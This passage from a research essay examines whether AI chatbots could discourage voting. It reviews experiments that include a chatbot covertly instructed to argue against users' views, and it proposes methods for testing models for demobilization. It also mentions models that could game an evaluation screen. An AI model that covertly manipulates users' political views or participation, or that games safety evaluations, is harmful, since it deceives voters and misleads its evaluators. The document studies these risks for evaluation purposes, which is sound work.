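The Canadian and Polish chatbots changed people's preferences more than three times as much as the American ones did, but their effect on stated likelihood of voting was no larger or more consistent. As with petition signing, a conversation that is good at changing opinions isn't necessarily good at changing whether people act. Anyone predicting the effects on participation from the effects on preference would have wrongly expected the largest changes in Canada and Poland.

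These experiments also had no neutral group, so they would miss any effect that both chatbots shared.

### Changes among likely and unlikely voters

Lin and colleagues also split the Canadian and Polish participants by how likely they had first said they were to vote. Among Carney's supporters who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot, the average answer rose by 5.4 points for those who started below 100 and fell by 1.2 for those who started at 100. The pattern was similar among Poilievre's supporters who talked to the pro-Poilievre chatbot. Their average rose by 5.6 points for those who started below 100 and fell by 0.9 for those who started at 100, though that fall wasn't statistically significant.

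Even if the conversation had no effect, regression toward the mean would make reluctant voters appear more willing to vote and committed voters slightly less willing. This pattern alone therefore doesn't show that the chatbot caused either change.

The supplement attributes the fall in the Polish results among people who started at 100 to regression toward the mean, but attributes the rise among everyone else to the chatbot. Regression toward the mean should contribute to both changes. The rise may still be partly real, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much.

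For the US experiment, the researchers compared people with similar starting answers who talked to either their own candidate's chatbot or the opponent's. This is a better comparison because regression toward the mean largely cancels out. Among people who started below 100, the gap between the two groups was 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters, much larger than among those who started at 100. This is reasonable evidence that what a chatbot argues matters more to people who aren't yet certain to vote. It doesn't show whether their own candidate's chatbot raised their answers or the opponent's lowered them.

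### From survey answers to votes

All of these results measure what people said they would do. The political scientist Christopher Mann measured actual turnout in an experiment with a chatbot that predated large language models, and found that the chatbot raised it. So a conversation with software can change whether people vote, at least when the software encourages them to.

A Caltech study looked instead at how AI-written messages affect voters' confidence in elections. But greater confidence doesn't necessarily raise turnout. In Cao and Athey's experiment, a message that increased trust in election results seems to have reduced turnout, and a reassuring chatbot could have the same effect.

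### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, people had one conversation arranged by the researchers. Most people who use AI choose what to talk about and come back week after week. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion under these conditions in the months before the 2026 US midterm elections.

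The researchers built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice input and a daily news digest, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 people enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. After four weeks of ordinary use, 3,160 of them were still active and fit the randomization scheme, and the researchers randomly assigned each to one of three groups.

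In the stealth group, the chatbot argued against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks. During the final survey, one of these two groups had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while the other and the stealth group talked about autumn.

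Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If people's answers had been votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would have shifted the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, although the stealth estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the stealth effect grew over time.

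Part of the reason is that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. This was after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the platform because exposure was so low. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

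A hidden instruction to discourage voting would have the same problem. Only 1,501 of the 202,521 conversations on the platform during those eight weeks were about the midterms, roughly one for every two participants. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which found that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting. People may well ask more about elections in the last weeks of a campaign, which the experiment didn't cover.

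A chatbot could also discourage people from voting without mentioning it, by being a little too cynical whenever politics, public policy or social issues came up. In the Anthropic analysis, nearly 6% of conversations touched on these subjects, more than ten times the share about elections. Whether such cynicism would affect turnout is unknown, but it could appear in many more conversations than an argument about a single policy or election.

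Hidden instructions can still work, even though the stealth effect was small. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to argue to some of them that social media is good for mental health and to be balanced with the rest. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations while it was running and by 0.10 three weeks later. By nine weeks the effect was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant. Someone who asks a chatbot whether voting is worthwhile has likewise raised the subject themselves, so a biased answer could affect them more than the basic income result suggests. If the effect faded as quickly, a biased answer in October would affect voting in a November election more than one in August.

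People noticed the stealth persuasion to some extent. Compared with the group that had no persuasive conversation, they were slightly more likely to say that the platform was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that used its chatbot to discourage voting would similarly risk losing users, and would probably face legal risk too.

The experiment didn't measure participation, though. The article reports on opinions about basic income, attitudes to AI, ratings of the platform and how much people used it. It also reports on trust in the chatbot, on which the stealth instruction had no detectable effect. It has no results for trust in elections or government, political efficacy or intention to vote. The last survey closed on October 1, about a month before the election, and the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up because the first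 results were so small.

Turnout could still be added to the study, because Velez and colleagues recruited everyone from state voter files and already have their past voting records. Matching participants to the 2026 records should be straightforward, although the article mentions no plan for it. In the 2022 midterms, 61% of the randomized participants voted. If turnout was similar in 2026, comparing the 1,422 people in the stealth group with the 1,738 others would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five percentage points. That is more than twice the effect of a canvassing visit in New Haven for everyone on the canvassers' list, so the comparison would be likely to detect only an implausibly large effect. It also couldn't show whether regular chatbot use makes people more or less likely to vote, because all three groups used a chatbot.

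## How could a model evaluation detect demobilization?

Researchers have tried most of the methods needed to test for demobilization, but in separate experiments. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compared persuasive conversations with neutral ones, Lin and colleagues analysed each candidate's supporters separately, and Velez and colleagues recruited people from voter files so they could later check who voted. The protocol proposed below combines these methods and relies on inference where they leave gaps. Nobody appears to have run it as a whole.

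The aim is to estimate how much a conversation changes turnout among candidate A's supporters, candidate B's supporters and undecided people:

effect = share who vote after the political conversation − share who vote after a neutral conversation

A negative effect on turnout is demobilization. Researchers should sort people by the preference they gave before the conversation, and count everyone they assigned to a group, including people who left early. Undecided people need a separate estimate because, if Krupnikov's theory is right, an attack can help them choose a candidate while discouraging people who have already chosen. The same calculation works for petitions and consultations, with signing or replying in place of voting.

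### Five kinds of conversation

The neutral conversation is the baseline. The petition experiments used subjects such as recycling, and *DeliberationBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots influence people's views on policy, used travel. Half of the policy topics in that test concerned how chatbots interact with people, so simply talking to one might have changed participants' views. A turnout study has a similar problem, because a dull or friendly chat could affect someone's mood whatever its subject. Each model should therefore hold its own neutral conversations, about as long as its political ones.

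Two more groups talk to a chatbot that argues for candidate A or candidate B. Researchers should assign participants to these groups at random, regardless of preference, so that some hear arguments for their own side and others hear arguments against it. No chatbot in any of the five groups urges people to stay home, since that could keep real people from voting.

Participants in the fourth group ask an ordinary assistant whatever they like about the election. Most people would encounter a chatbot's political answers this way, and the answers could discourage them from voting without anyone intending it. States United's *Intelligence Gaps* reports that AI tools are slow to pick up changes in candidate information and don't consistently direct voters to their state's official election website. Researchers have also tested informative chatbots. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments by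 Semra Sevi and colleagues, who invited nearly 2,900 young voters with no party affiliation to use a chatbot that explained where the parties stood. Sevi reported large effects on knowledge. Using such a group to look for lower turnout is an inference from this work.

The fifth group has a conversation that encourages them to vote, to show that the study can detect a change in turnout. *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?* (Mann, 2020) found that a simpler chatbot could raise turnout. If encouragement worked as well as a doorstep conversation in New Haven, a study with 5,000 people per group would almost certainly detect the effect. If it worked only as well as a text message, the study would almost always miss it, and finding no effect from the other conversations would then mean very little.

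| Conversation | Purpose | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Non-political subject | Baseline | Published practice |
| Argues for A | Effects on each side and on undecided people | Published practice, but without a neutral group or voting records |
| Argues for B | The same, in the other direction | The same |
| Ordinary assistant | Unintended effects | Published for opinions and knowledge; inference for turnout |
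| Encourages voting | Shows that the study can detect a change | Published as a way to raise turnout; inference as a check |

The neutral group should be about twice as large as each of the others because all four comparisons use it. In their second petition experiment, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues aimed for 2,000 people in the control group and 1,000 for each persuasion strategy. With 5,000 people in each political group and 60% turnout, doubling the neutral group to 10,000 would narrow the margin of error from 1.9 points to 1.7.

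### Finding enough occasional voters

People who agree to take part in political research vote more than others do. Velez and colleagues' records show this pattern at each stage of their study.

| People | Voted in 2022 | Voted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Active registered voters in the three states | 48.2% | 72.2% |
| Invited | 45.5% | 72.7% |
| Randomly assigned | 61.0% | 83.1% |
| Answered the final survey | 62.5% | 83.9% |

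People who hadn't voted in 2024 made up 28% of registered voters but only 16% of those who answered the final survey. A study that accepted every volunteer would therefore include too few of the people least certain to vote.

Researchers can correct for this by using the voter file to set quotas based on how often people vote, such as in none, some or all of the last four general elections. They should recruit extra people from the middle group, the occasional voters. Suppose a conversation lowers turnout by three points among occasional voters and has no effect on anyone else. If occasional voters are 20% of the sample, average turnout falls by 0.6 points, and if they are 60%, it falls by 1.8. Detecting the larger fall takes about a ninth as many people. The researchers can then weight the results to match the voter file and estimate the effect on all registered voters.

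Published studies have recruited from voter files, but the quotas are an inference. Researchers should randomly assign participants within sets of people who have similar voting histories and preferences, so that no group starts with more habitual voters. Velez and colleagues similarly sorted participants into blocks of 20 by their opinion of basic income, their trust in the platform and how much they had used it.

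### What to measure, and when

A survey a few weeks before the conversation should ask which candidate people favour, how firmly, and how likely they are to vote. Asking early makes the study's purpose less obvious. The survey may slightly increase turnout in every group, as other election surveys sometimes have.

Just after the conversation, participants should answer the voting questions again, with "would not vote" as an option. Separate questions should cover efficacy, cynicism, interest, duty and how close participants expect the race to be. Participants should also say when, where and how they can vote, because a chatbot could keep someone from voting by giving the wrong date.

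Researchers should repeat these questions a few weeks later to see whether any change lasted. They should then check turnout even if the answers barely changed, because a small change in answers doesn't always mean a small change in voting.

If everyone talks to the chatbot the day before the election, researchers will learn little about the effect of a conversation in September. Assigning people random dates over the last six weeks of the campaign would show whether the effect fades, although each period would then have fewer participants. After the election, researchers check official turnout records for everyone they assigned.

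Evaluators should also count, for each group, the conversations in which the chatbot gave reasons not to vote, gave false information about voting or claimed that all politicians are corrupt. Lin and colleagues didn't publish such a count. A second language model can do most of the counting, as long as people check a sample of its work. Velez and colleagues used one to judge whether their chatbot had brought up basic income naturally.

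### Counting the people who stay home

A transition table shows what people did, grouped by the candidate they favoured before the conversation. Each row of this invented example covers 1,000 supporters of candidate A.

| Conversation | Vote for A | Vote for B | Abstain | A's share among those voting | A's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 700 | 10 | 290 | 98.6% | 690 |
| Discourages 50 people | 650 | 10 | 340 | 98.5% | 640 |
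| Converts 25 people | 675 | 35 | 290 | 95.1% | 640 |

Both political conversations reduce A's margin by 50 votes. The one that converts people lowers A's vote share by 3.5 points, but the one that discourages people from voting lowers it by only about 0.1. An analysis restricted to people who voted would detect the conversion but miss the demobilization.

Leaving non-voters out of the analysis of a persuasion experiment would remove the people whom the conversation had kept from voting. The restriction can be reasonable when a study hasn't tried to influence its participants. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) used a survey taken after Germany's 2025 federal election to compare chatbots' voting advice with people's actual choices. It covered only the 6,022 respondents who reported voting, because the others had made no choice to compare.

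Official records show whether people voted but not for whom, so researchers have to fill in the vote choices in the table from a survey after the election. Some people who voted won't answer the survey, and they need their own column, "voted, choice unknown". Counting them as abstainers would exaggerate demobilization, and dropping them would make the groups less comparable.

### People who leave early

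In their petition experiments, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues lost 4.0% and 2.9% of participants after assigning them to a conversation. They found no evidence that dropout differed between models or persuasion strategies. In the study by Velez and colleagues, about 81% of each group answered the final survey. The researchers also used a test based on 20 characteristics and found no sign that different kinds of people had dropped out of different groups.

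A study of demobilization should make both checks, but dropout could still bias its results. Equal numbers of people might leave the two conversations for different reasons, such as boredom with recycling in the neutral one and weariness with politics in the political one. Suppose 4% leave each group. In the most extreme case, everyone who left the neutral conversation would have voted and nobody who left the political one would have, so the survey would miss a four-point fall in turnout. This is very unlikely, but a much smaller imbalance could hide a one-point effect.

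The main analysis should use official records for everyone assigned, whether or not they finished the study. For survey answers, researchers should report how the results change under pessimistic assumptions about the people who dropped out. Any attention check should come before the conversation, because someone who loses interest in politics during it may answer carelessly afterwards, and excluding that person would remove part of the effect.

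### Several outcomes, several chances to be wrong

A study with five conversations, three sets of people and a dozen survey questions will produce some striking results by chance. It should therefore have one main outcome, turnout in official records, and two planned comparisons. The first covers people who talked to a chatbot that argued against their candidate, and it combines both sides' supporters to make the estimate more precise. The second covers everyone who used the ordinary assistant. The study should also report separate estimates for each side, which will be less certain.

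The Holm correction is a good way to handle the remaining outcomes. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Velez and colleagues used it for eight questions about their platform. Their finding that people saw the stealth chatbot as more biased had a p-value of roughly 0.006 before correction and 0.049 after. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among significant results.

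Corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to prevent false alarms, but in a safety test a missed harm may be worse. With these corrections, measuring more outcomes makes it harder for any of them to reach significance, and easier for the developer to report no effect. An equivalence test avoids this problem because the developer has to show that any effect is small. If a model passes only when every outcome passes, measuring more outcomes makes the test harder to pass, and no correction is necessary.

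### When can a report claim that there was no effect?

With 5,000 people in each group and 60% turnout, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in turnout extends about 1.9 percentage points either way. Even if the same number of people voted in both groups, the result would be consistent with a one-point fall in turnout. The interval is wider for each side's supporters. If 2,000 people in each group support A, it extends about three points either way.

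Before reporting "no effect", researchers should run an equivalence test. Before seeing any results, they choose the smallest change that would matter, say one percentage point. Then they test whether the data rule out a larger change in either direction. At the usual 5% significance level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −1 and +1. With 5,000 people per group, that interval extends 1.6 points either side of the estimate, so the study would fail the test even if its estimate were exactly zero.

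The table shows how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of passing if the true effect is zero and turnout is 60%.

| Change to rule out | Rise or fall | Fall only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 10,300 | 7,400 |
| 1 point | 41,100 | 29,700 |
| 0.5 points | 164,000 | 119,000 |

The last column is for a developer who claims only that a model doesn't reduce turnout. Adjusting for past voting would lower all the figures. If past voting explained 30% of the variation in turnout, ruling out a one-point fall would take about 20,800 people per group.

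Choosing the limit is partly a political judgement. Northeastern University (2026) reported that ordinary text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in 2018. With a one-point limit, a model could pass even if it lowered turnout among its users by more than those messages raised it. That may be acceptable if few people discuss elections with the model, since a one-point fall among 5% of voters lowers overall turnout by only 0.05 points. But the developer should make that argument openly and keep the effect on users separate from the share of voters who use the model, because that share can grow quickly after a test.

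### Comparing one model with another

Studies of opinions can compare models using a few thousand conversations because effects on opinions are often ten points or more. Chen and colleagues compared seven models by combining the results from the two sets of instructions they had given each one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) estimated separate effects for six models, each relative to a neutral chat with GPT-4o.

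Ranking models by turnout is much harder. If seven models had exactly the same effect and 5,000 people talked to each, turnout for the worst-looking model would typically be about 0.9 percentage points below the average by chance alone. A newspaper could easily misreport that gap as evidence that the model stops people from voting. Detecting a true half-point difference between two models would take about 150,000 people for each. It makes more sense to compare models on survey answers and on what the models write, and to pool the models when estimating the effect on turnout.

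The conversations should also resemble real use. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiments, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to about 51 words and a human writing speed, its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than champion debaters who had trained against it. Results from long replies on a website may therefore not apply well to text messages.

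A model can also change while a study is running. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) repeatedly asked models a fixed set of questions during the campaign, partly to track the effects of updates and new safeguards. Researchers running a turnout study could ask such questions daily and record any sudden change in the answers. Ideally, the developer would keep the tested version unchanged until the last conversation ends.

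### Weeks of ordinary use

A single conversation can't show whether months of slightly cynical answers make people less likely to participate. To find out, researchers could copy much of Velez and colleagues' experiment, with several weeks of ordinary use followed by eight weeks with one of two versions of an assistant. They would also need a group without the assistant, to detect any effect that both versions shared. Many people in that group would use another chatbot, so the comparison would measure the effect of being offered this assistant.

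Many participants will hardly discuss politics. Analysing only those who do could bias the results, because the assistant's answers may affect who keeps asking. Velez and colleagues avoided this problem by replaying conversations from before random assignment under the new instructions and counting how often basic income came up. These counts predicted who would later encounter the subject. The third of the stealth group with the highest predictions had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations about it, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third. Because the predictions used only behaviour from before assignment, researchers can compare groups among people with high predictions and keep the benefits of random assignment.

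Recruitment may be the biggest obstacle. Velez and colleagues invited nearly 1,600 people for each one they assigned. At that rate, two groups of 29,700 would require about 93 million invitations. They paid each participant up to $56 over the eight weeks, which would total up to $3.3 million for a study of that size. Only a company with an established chatbot could avoid this recruitment and expense, by randomly assigning its existing users to different versions, but it would need their consent to check their voting records.

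### Trials inside campaign text messages

During the 2026 US midterms, some campaigns used language models to text voters. The systems could hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters cared about and sometimes trying to change their minds (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026).

The company Convos sells a service that trains an AI agent on a candidate's biography, policies and events, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, Convos and the group Defend Our Courts used such an agent to text voters listed as undecided, Wisconsin Public Radio reported. The agent offered to answer questions about Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate, who won.

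A trial inside one of these campaigns would study voters who weren't paid to talk to a chatbot, but its usefulness would depend on when they were randomly assigned. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a person usually writes the first text, and the AI takes over only if the voter replies. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another company in the business, told NPR that his firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts.

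Suppose each text went to a different person, so that about 1% of recipients had a conversation, and that a conversation lowers turnout by two percentage points. If researchers randomly chose whom to text, turnout would fall by an average of only 0.02 points among everyone texted. Detecting that drop at 60% turnout would take about 94 million people per group. The first text could also raise turnout by reminding people of the election, which would hide the effect of the conversation.

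If researchers instead text everyone and randomly assign only those who reply, they need about 9,400 people per group, or 18,800 in all. That is fewer than the number of conversations Vector Political had already held. Half would talk to the AI agent, and the other half would get a fixed automatic reply with a link to the campaign's website. This is a version of the placebo design used in canvassing, though applying it to AI texting is an inference.

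California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose in the first message that a virtual assistant is replying. Both groups would get automatic replies, so the same disclosure could be accurate for everyone. People who dislike AI could then drop out before random assignment, so their leaving would not make the groups different.

Such a trial would compare the AI conversation with a link, not with no message or a neutral chat. It would test one campaign's instructions as much as the underlying model. If the campaign texted only undecided voters, as in Wisconsin, the trial couldn't show whether the agent discourages the other side's supporters. Publishing the results could also be difficult. Santalucia told NPR that clients don't want to reveal their methods and aren't sure how the public would react. A campaign that found its agent had kept the other side's supporters from voting would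 have little reason to announce it, so researchers should secure the right to publish before the campaign sends any texts.

### Is this too much to ask for every new model?

Developers could reasonably object that they can't run a study of this size before each release. Five groups of 29,700 people would cost about $355,000, not counting follow-up surveys and record matching, based on the $2.39 that Chen and colleagues estimated for a conversation with a paid Prolific user. A large company could afford that, but it can't arrange a national election, and official records arrive only afterwards. By then, a newer model may have replaced the one in the study.

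Developers could screen each new model with cheap tests and check those tests against turnout when there is a suitable election. The cheapest test needs no participants. Developers would give every model the same few thousand real opening messages about politics, then count the replies that discourage voting or contain false information about it. Velez and colleagues used a similar method to compare replies to 437 opening messages under different instructions.

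Such a screen can also mislead. In a test with 100 opening messages, their chatbot raised basic income in 30% of conversations when its instructions favoured the policy and 23% when they opposed it. In the first week of real use, it raised the subject with 29% of the participants assigned the favourable instructions and 16% of those assigned the opposing ones, a wider gap than in the test. Over the full eight weeks, the subject came up in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

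Simulating voters is another inexpensive option. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) gave artificial voters demographic profiles and a social network, showed them different messages and used a language model to determine whether each one voted. But another language model had supplied their initial likelihood of voting, so both the starting likelihoods and the final turnout depended on models' assumptions about voters. Simulations could help developers find conversations worth examining further, but they can't show how many real people would stay home.

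Researchers could then test concerning models and major new releases in a survey experiment with several thousand people, using the five conversations above. They would run the full turnout study once per national election and include some older models to check whether the cheap measures had predicted the results correctly.

There are good reasons to doubt that survey answers would reveal demobilization. The conversations that changed opinions most didn't get the most petition signatures, and messages like those that raised trust in survey experiments didn't raise it in the Texas field experiment that Scimex described. Stated likelihood of voting is a closer measure of turnout than opinions are, but nobody has tested whether it can identify which AI conversations reduce turnout.

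Small effects also make a screen hard to check. Suppose researchers test many kinds of conversation on 5,000 people each, and the conversations' true effects on turnout typically differ from the average by 0.3 percentage points. Chance typically moves each group's turnout by about 0.7 points, so even a screen that predicted the true effects perfectly would correlate with the measured effects at only about 0.4. Including conversations with very different effects, such as the one that encourages voting, would make the check more informative.

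Developers might also learn to pass the screen without fixing the problem. If the screen rewards reminders to vote, a model could add one to every cynical answer. That is another reason to repeat the turnout check instead of relying on an old result.

Inexpensive screening is still worthwhile, because a model that often gives people the wrong election date needs fixing whether or not anyone has measured the effect on turnout. But until researchers have checked a screen against voting records, a developer whose model passes should report that it found no warning signs, not that the model has no effect on participation.

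### What a report should disclose

Readers need the following information to judge a test for demobilization:

- The exact model version, its instructions, the dates of the conversations and any changes during the study.
- How many people the researchers invited, assigned and lost in each group, and how often those people had voted before.
- The effect on turnout among each side's supporters and undecided people, with confidence intervals, counting everyone assigned.
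- The full transition table, including people who voted but didn't say for whom.
- The limit for the equivalence test, when the researchers chose it and whether the result passed.
- Every outcome they measured, which ones they had named in advance and how they corrected for multiple tests.
- How often the chatbot discouraged voting or gave false information about it.
- Whether the conversation that encouraged voting produced a detectable rise.
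- If there are no voting records, which cheaper measure took their place and when anyone last checked it against turnout.

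## What can be tested without discouraging real voters?

If a study finds that a conversation demobilizes voters, it has already done harm by keeping some participants from voting. In the full turnout study, a conversation that lowered turnout by one percentage point would keep about 300 of the 29,700 people in a group from voting. A few hundred votes can decide a local race, so the study could also affect candidates and other voters in the district, who, unlike the participants, never agreed to take part.

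### The Montana mailer

The best-known cautionary case is an experiment that tried to raise turnout. In October 2014, political scientists at Stanford University and Dartmouth College mailed a flyer to 102,780 registered voters in Montana, about 15% of the total. The flyer placed the candidates in two nonpartisan state Supreme Court races on a scale from liberal to conservative. It also carried the state's Great Seal and was labeled a "Voter Information Guide." Residents started complaining as soon as the flyers arrived, according to *McCulloch v. Stanford and Dartmouth*, the Montana Commissioner of Political Practices' ruling on a complaint by the secretary of state.

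At US universities, institutional review boards vet research on people. Dartmouth's board had seen only a smaller prototype for New Hampshire that didn't use a state seal. The Stanford researchers never submitted the project to their board, and the university later called this an oversight.

A proper review might not have stopped the project. *Protecting the Community*, an article that draws on the commissioner's files, argues that review boards protect individual subjects, as in medical research, and are poorly suited to protecting everyone else. A flyer does little harm to the person who reads it, but if it changes who sits on a Supreme Court, it affects people who never saw it.

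The universities sent the recipients an apology, which cost $51,343 to print and mail. According to Talking Points Memo's *More On That Montana Political Science Project Gone So Wrong*, the letter asked them to ignore the flyer and said that "no research project should risk disrupting an election." It arrived before election day, but mail voting had been open for weeks, so some recipients had probably already voted.

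The universities argued that the flyer only gave voters information. The commissioner replied that Montana's campaign law has no exception for academic research, and in 2015 he found that the universities had broken it. Each paid nearly $6,800 to settle the complaint, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

### What the profession's principles allow

Under the American Political Science Association's *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research*, adopted in April 2020, researchers should generally not compromise the integrity of a political process without the consent of the people they directly involve. Studies with minimal risk are an exception. For example, a study using Facebook advertisements that copy ordinary campaign advertising can qualify if the advertisements contain nothing false or misleading and the study is too small to alter the election result.

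Under the same guidance, concerns about political impact don't apply to a laboratory experiment if people knowingly take part and it measures what they do in the laboratory, even if taking part happens to change how they vote later. A turnout study that checks voting records doesn't qualify, because it measures behaviour in a real election.

APSA's principles are guidance, and researchers who depart from them are supposed to explain why. The principle on political impact doesn't usually cover studies of something a third party is doing anyway, such as a political party's canvassing. The principles leave open whether this also applies to a developer, which could argue that its chatbot already answers questions about elections, so studying the answers adds no risk.

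*Making a Difference* (Slough 2024) considers that part of the guidance insufficient. On this view, researchers who work with a partner are responsible for whatever random assignment changes. The study hardly changes what users experience if they would have had the same assistant anyway, but researchers who instruct the assistant to argue for one candidate are responsible for the whole effect.

### Could the experiment change who wins?

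Slough also proposes a way to answer this question before an experiment starts. It begins with the worst case, in which everyone whom the researchers contact might vote differently as a result:

maximum impact = share of registered voters contacted × the larger of a and 1 − a

Here *a* is the share of those people who would otherwise have voted for the likely winner. Researchers who can't estimate *a* should set it to 1, which gives the highest possible impact. Since a switched vote moves the margin by two, an experiment should go ahead only if twice the maximum impact is less than the expected margin. To be cautious, researchers use a low forecast that the real margin has only a 5% chance of falling below.

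In Montana, with *a* set to 1, the rule would have required a forecast margin of more than 205,560 votes in an election where 373,831 people voted. The flyer almost certainly changed far fewer votes than that. But the researchers couldn't have known that beforehand, and an average effect from earlier studies can hide large effects on particular groups.

The full chatbot study would pass more easily because the United States is so large. Four of its five groups, or 118,800 people, have political conversations. Spread evenly over the 435 House districts, they would number about 273 per district and could change the margin in each by at most 546 votes. If each conversation could also affect one other voter in the household, that limit would double.

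That still excludes many places. In Slough's simulation of Colorado's 2018 elections, forecasts for 33 of the 65 state House races and two of the seven US House races were too uncertain to allow any experiment. People also vote in several contests at once, and 273 people living close together could matter much more in a school board race than in one for Congress.

Few researchers appear to make such calculations. Slough found 129 election experiments in two public registries, and researchers discussed the possibility of changing an election's result as a design consideration in only two of them.

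Results from safe contests would also be a poor guide to the elections where demobilization matters most. In a district where one party always wins, supporters of the other party may already think voting is pointless, so a chatbot has less room to discourage them. Other voters may be easier to discourage than they would be in a close race.

### Is the risk worth taking?

The argument for testing is that people already ask chatbots about elections. If ordinary answers lowered turnout by one percentage point among 20 million users, 200,000 fewer people would vote in each national election, and nobody would know without a test. In the study's ordinary-assistant group, about 300 fewer people would vote, and some of them would have asked a chatbot the same questions anyway.

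Several things weaken this argument. The people who lose a vote in the study aren't necessarily the people who benefit from the findings. A developer may do nothing with the results, or the study may be too small to give a clear answer, in which case participants bear the risk for nothing. Testing many discouraging messages would also give campaigns a list of the most effective ones.

These objections are much stronger against a chatbot that researchers instruct to discourage people from voting than against an ordinary assistant. Researchers who give that instruction create a harm in order to measure it. People can already use an ordinary assistant on their own phones, and the developer would learn from the study about a product already in use. It seems reasonable to use voting records to test ordinary assistants and to limit deliberate discouragement to tasks unrelated to an election.

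### Safeguards and what they cost

Consent is the most obvious safeguard, but fully explaining the study can bias the result. People who hear that a chatbot might put them off voting may make a point of voting. APSA lets researchers withhold some information when the risk is minimal and says that deception with greater risk needs exceptional justification. One compromise is to describe the study to a small sample of similar people and ask whether they would object. Good Authority's *Ethics and Research in Comparative Politics* mentions a proposal to have a representative body of citizens give consent. This would suit elections better because the risk extends beyond the participants.

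Debriefing creates a more direct conflict. If researchers explain the experiment before election day and urge everyone to vote, turnout records will reflect the combined effect of the conversation and the debriefing. If they wait until after the election, anyone the conversation discouraged can no longer vote. Even a reminder before the election may not fully undo the harm. If it worked as well as the text messages in the 2018 experiment, it would raise turnout by 0.25 percentage points, a quarter of what is needed to offset a one-point fall.

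Researchers can give all participants the correct election date, deadlines and polling place as soon as the conversation ends. This would prevent mistakes about voting without revealing the study's purpose. It would also hide any effect of wrong instructions, but researchers can still count the wrong instructions by reading the conversations.

Equal numbers of each side's supporters should hear arguments against their own candidate, so that the margin stays the same if both sides respond equally. But if the arguments lead 1% of one side's supporters and 2% of the other's to stay home, a balanced design still favours one candidate. The sample in each contest should therefore also be small.

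A stopping rule can limit the damage. Turnout records arrive too late, so the rule has to use people's stated likelihood of voting. Researchers could pause the study if that falls by three points, which corresponds to about one percentage point of turnout by the rough conversion from the 2008 surveys. If they check five times at the usual 5% standard, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. That may be acceptable when a false alarm only delays a study. Researchers should correct a wrong election date immediately, without waiting for a statistical test.

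The law rules out some experiments, however careful they are. The US Voting Rights Act forbids intimidating, threatening or coercing voters. New Hampshire, where voters received the fake Biden calls, makes it a crime to knowingly deter people from voting with deceptive or misleading information. An honest argument that voting is a waste of time is generally lawful in the United States, but a study that deliberately gave voters the wrong date could break the law. Researchers don't need such a study, because they can count the wrong dates an AI gives without showing them to voters.

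### Letting people abstain from something smaller

A safer test would use a vote that matters less than a real election. Researchers could let participants vote on which of two charities the researchers should give $1,000 to, or skip the vote. Beforehand, one group would talk to a chatbot that argues that such votes are pointless, and the other would talk to a chatbot about gardening.

The vote needs to take some effort, such as returning the next day, or almost everyone will take part. But enough people still need to vote that participation has room to fall. If 75% of people vote after the neutral conversation, about 1,200 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%.

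Researchers can control this vote in ways they can't control an election. In the terms of the calculus of voting, they can change the perceived chance that one vote decides the result (p) by making the result look closer, the benefit of winning (B) by raising the prize, and the effort of voting (C) by lengthening the form. They could then find out whether a discouraging chatbot works by making people feel powerless or by making the choice seem unimportant.

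A vote about charities in a survey can't easily reproduce D, the sense of duty. Few people feel obliged to take part in one, while duty may be why many of them vote in real elections. The task therefore probably exaggerates how easily a chatbot could keep someone from voting in a real election. A fall in participation would still show that conversations can discourage people from taking part, which the petition experiments didn't test.

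Petitions and donations are closer to ordinary politics. APSA says inviting people to sign a petition is probably minimal risk in a democracy, but not under an authoritarian government that might punish signers. Even in a democracy, discouraging people from signing a real petition takes support away from its organisers. Researchers can avoid this by holding a vote about their own money instead.

The effects could still spread beyond the task. Someone who comes to believe that voting never changes anything may carry that belief into the next election. Researchers would reduce this risk by holding the experiment soon after an election, limiting the argument to the task, and explaining everything to participants at the end.

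### Auditing what chatbots write

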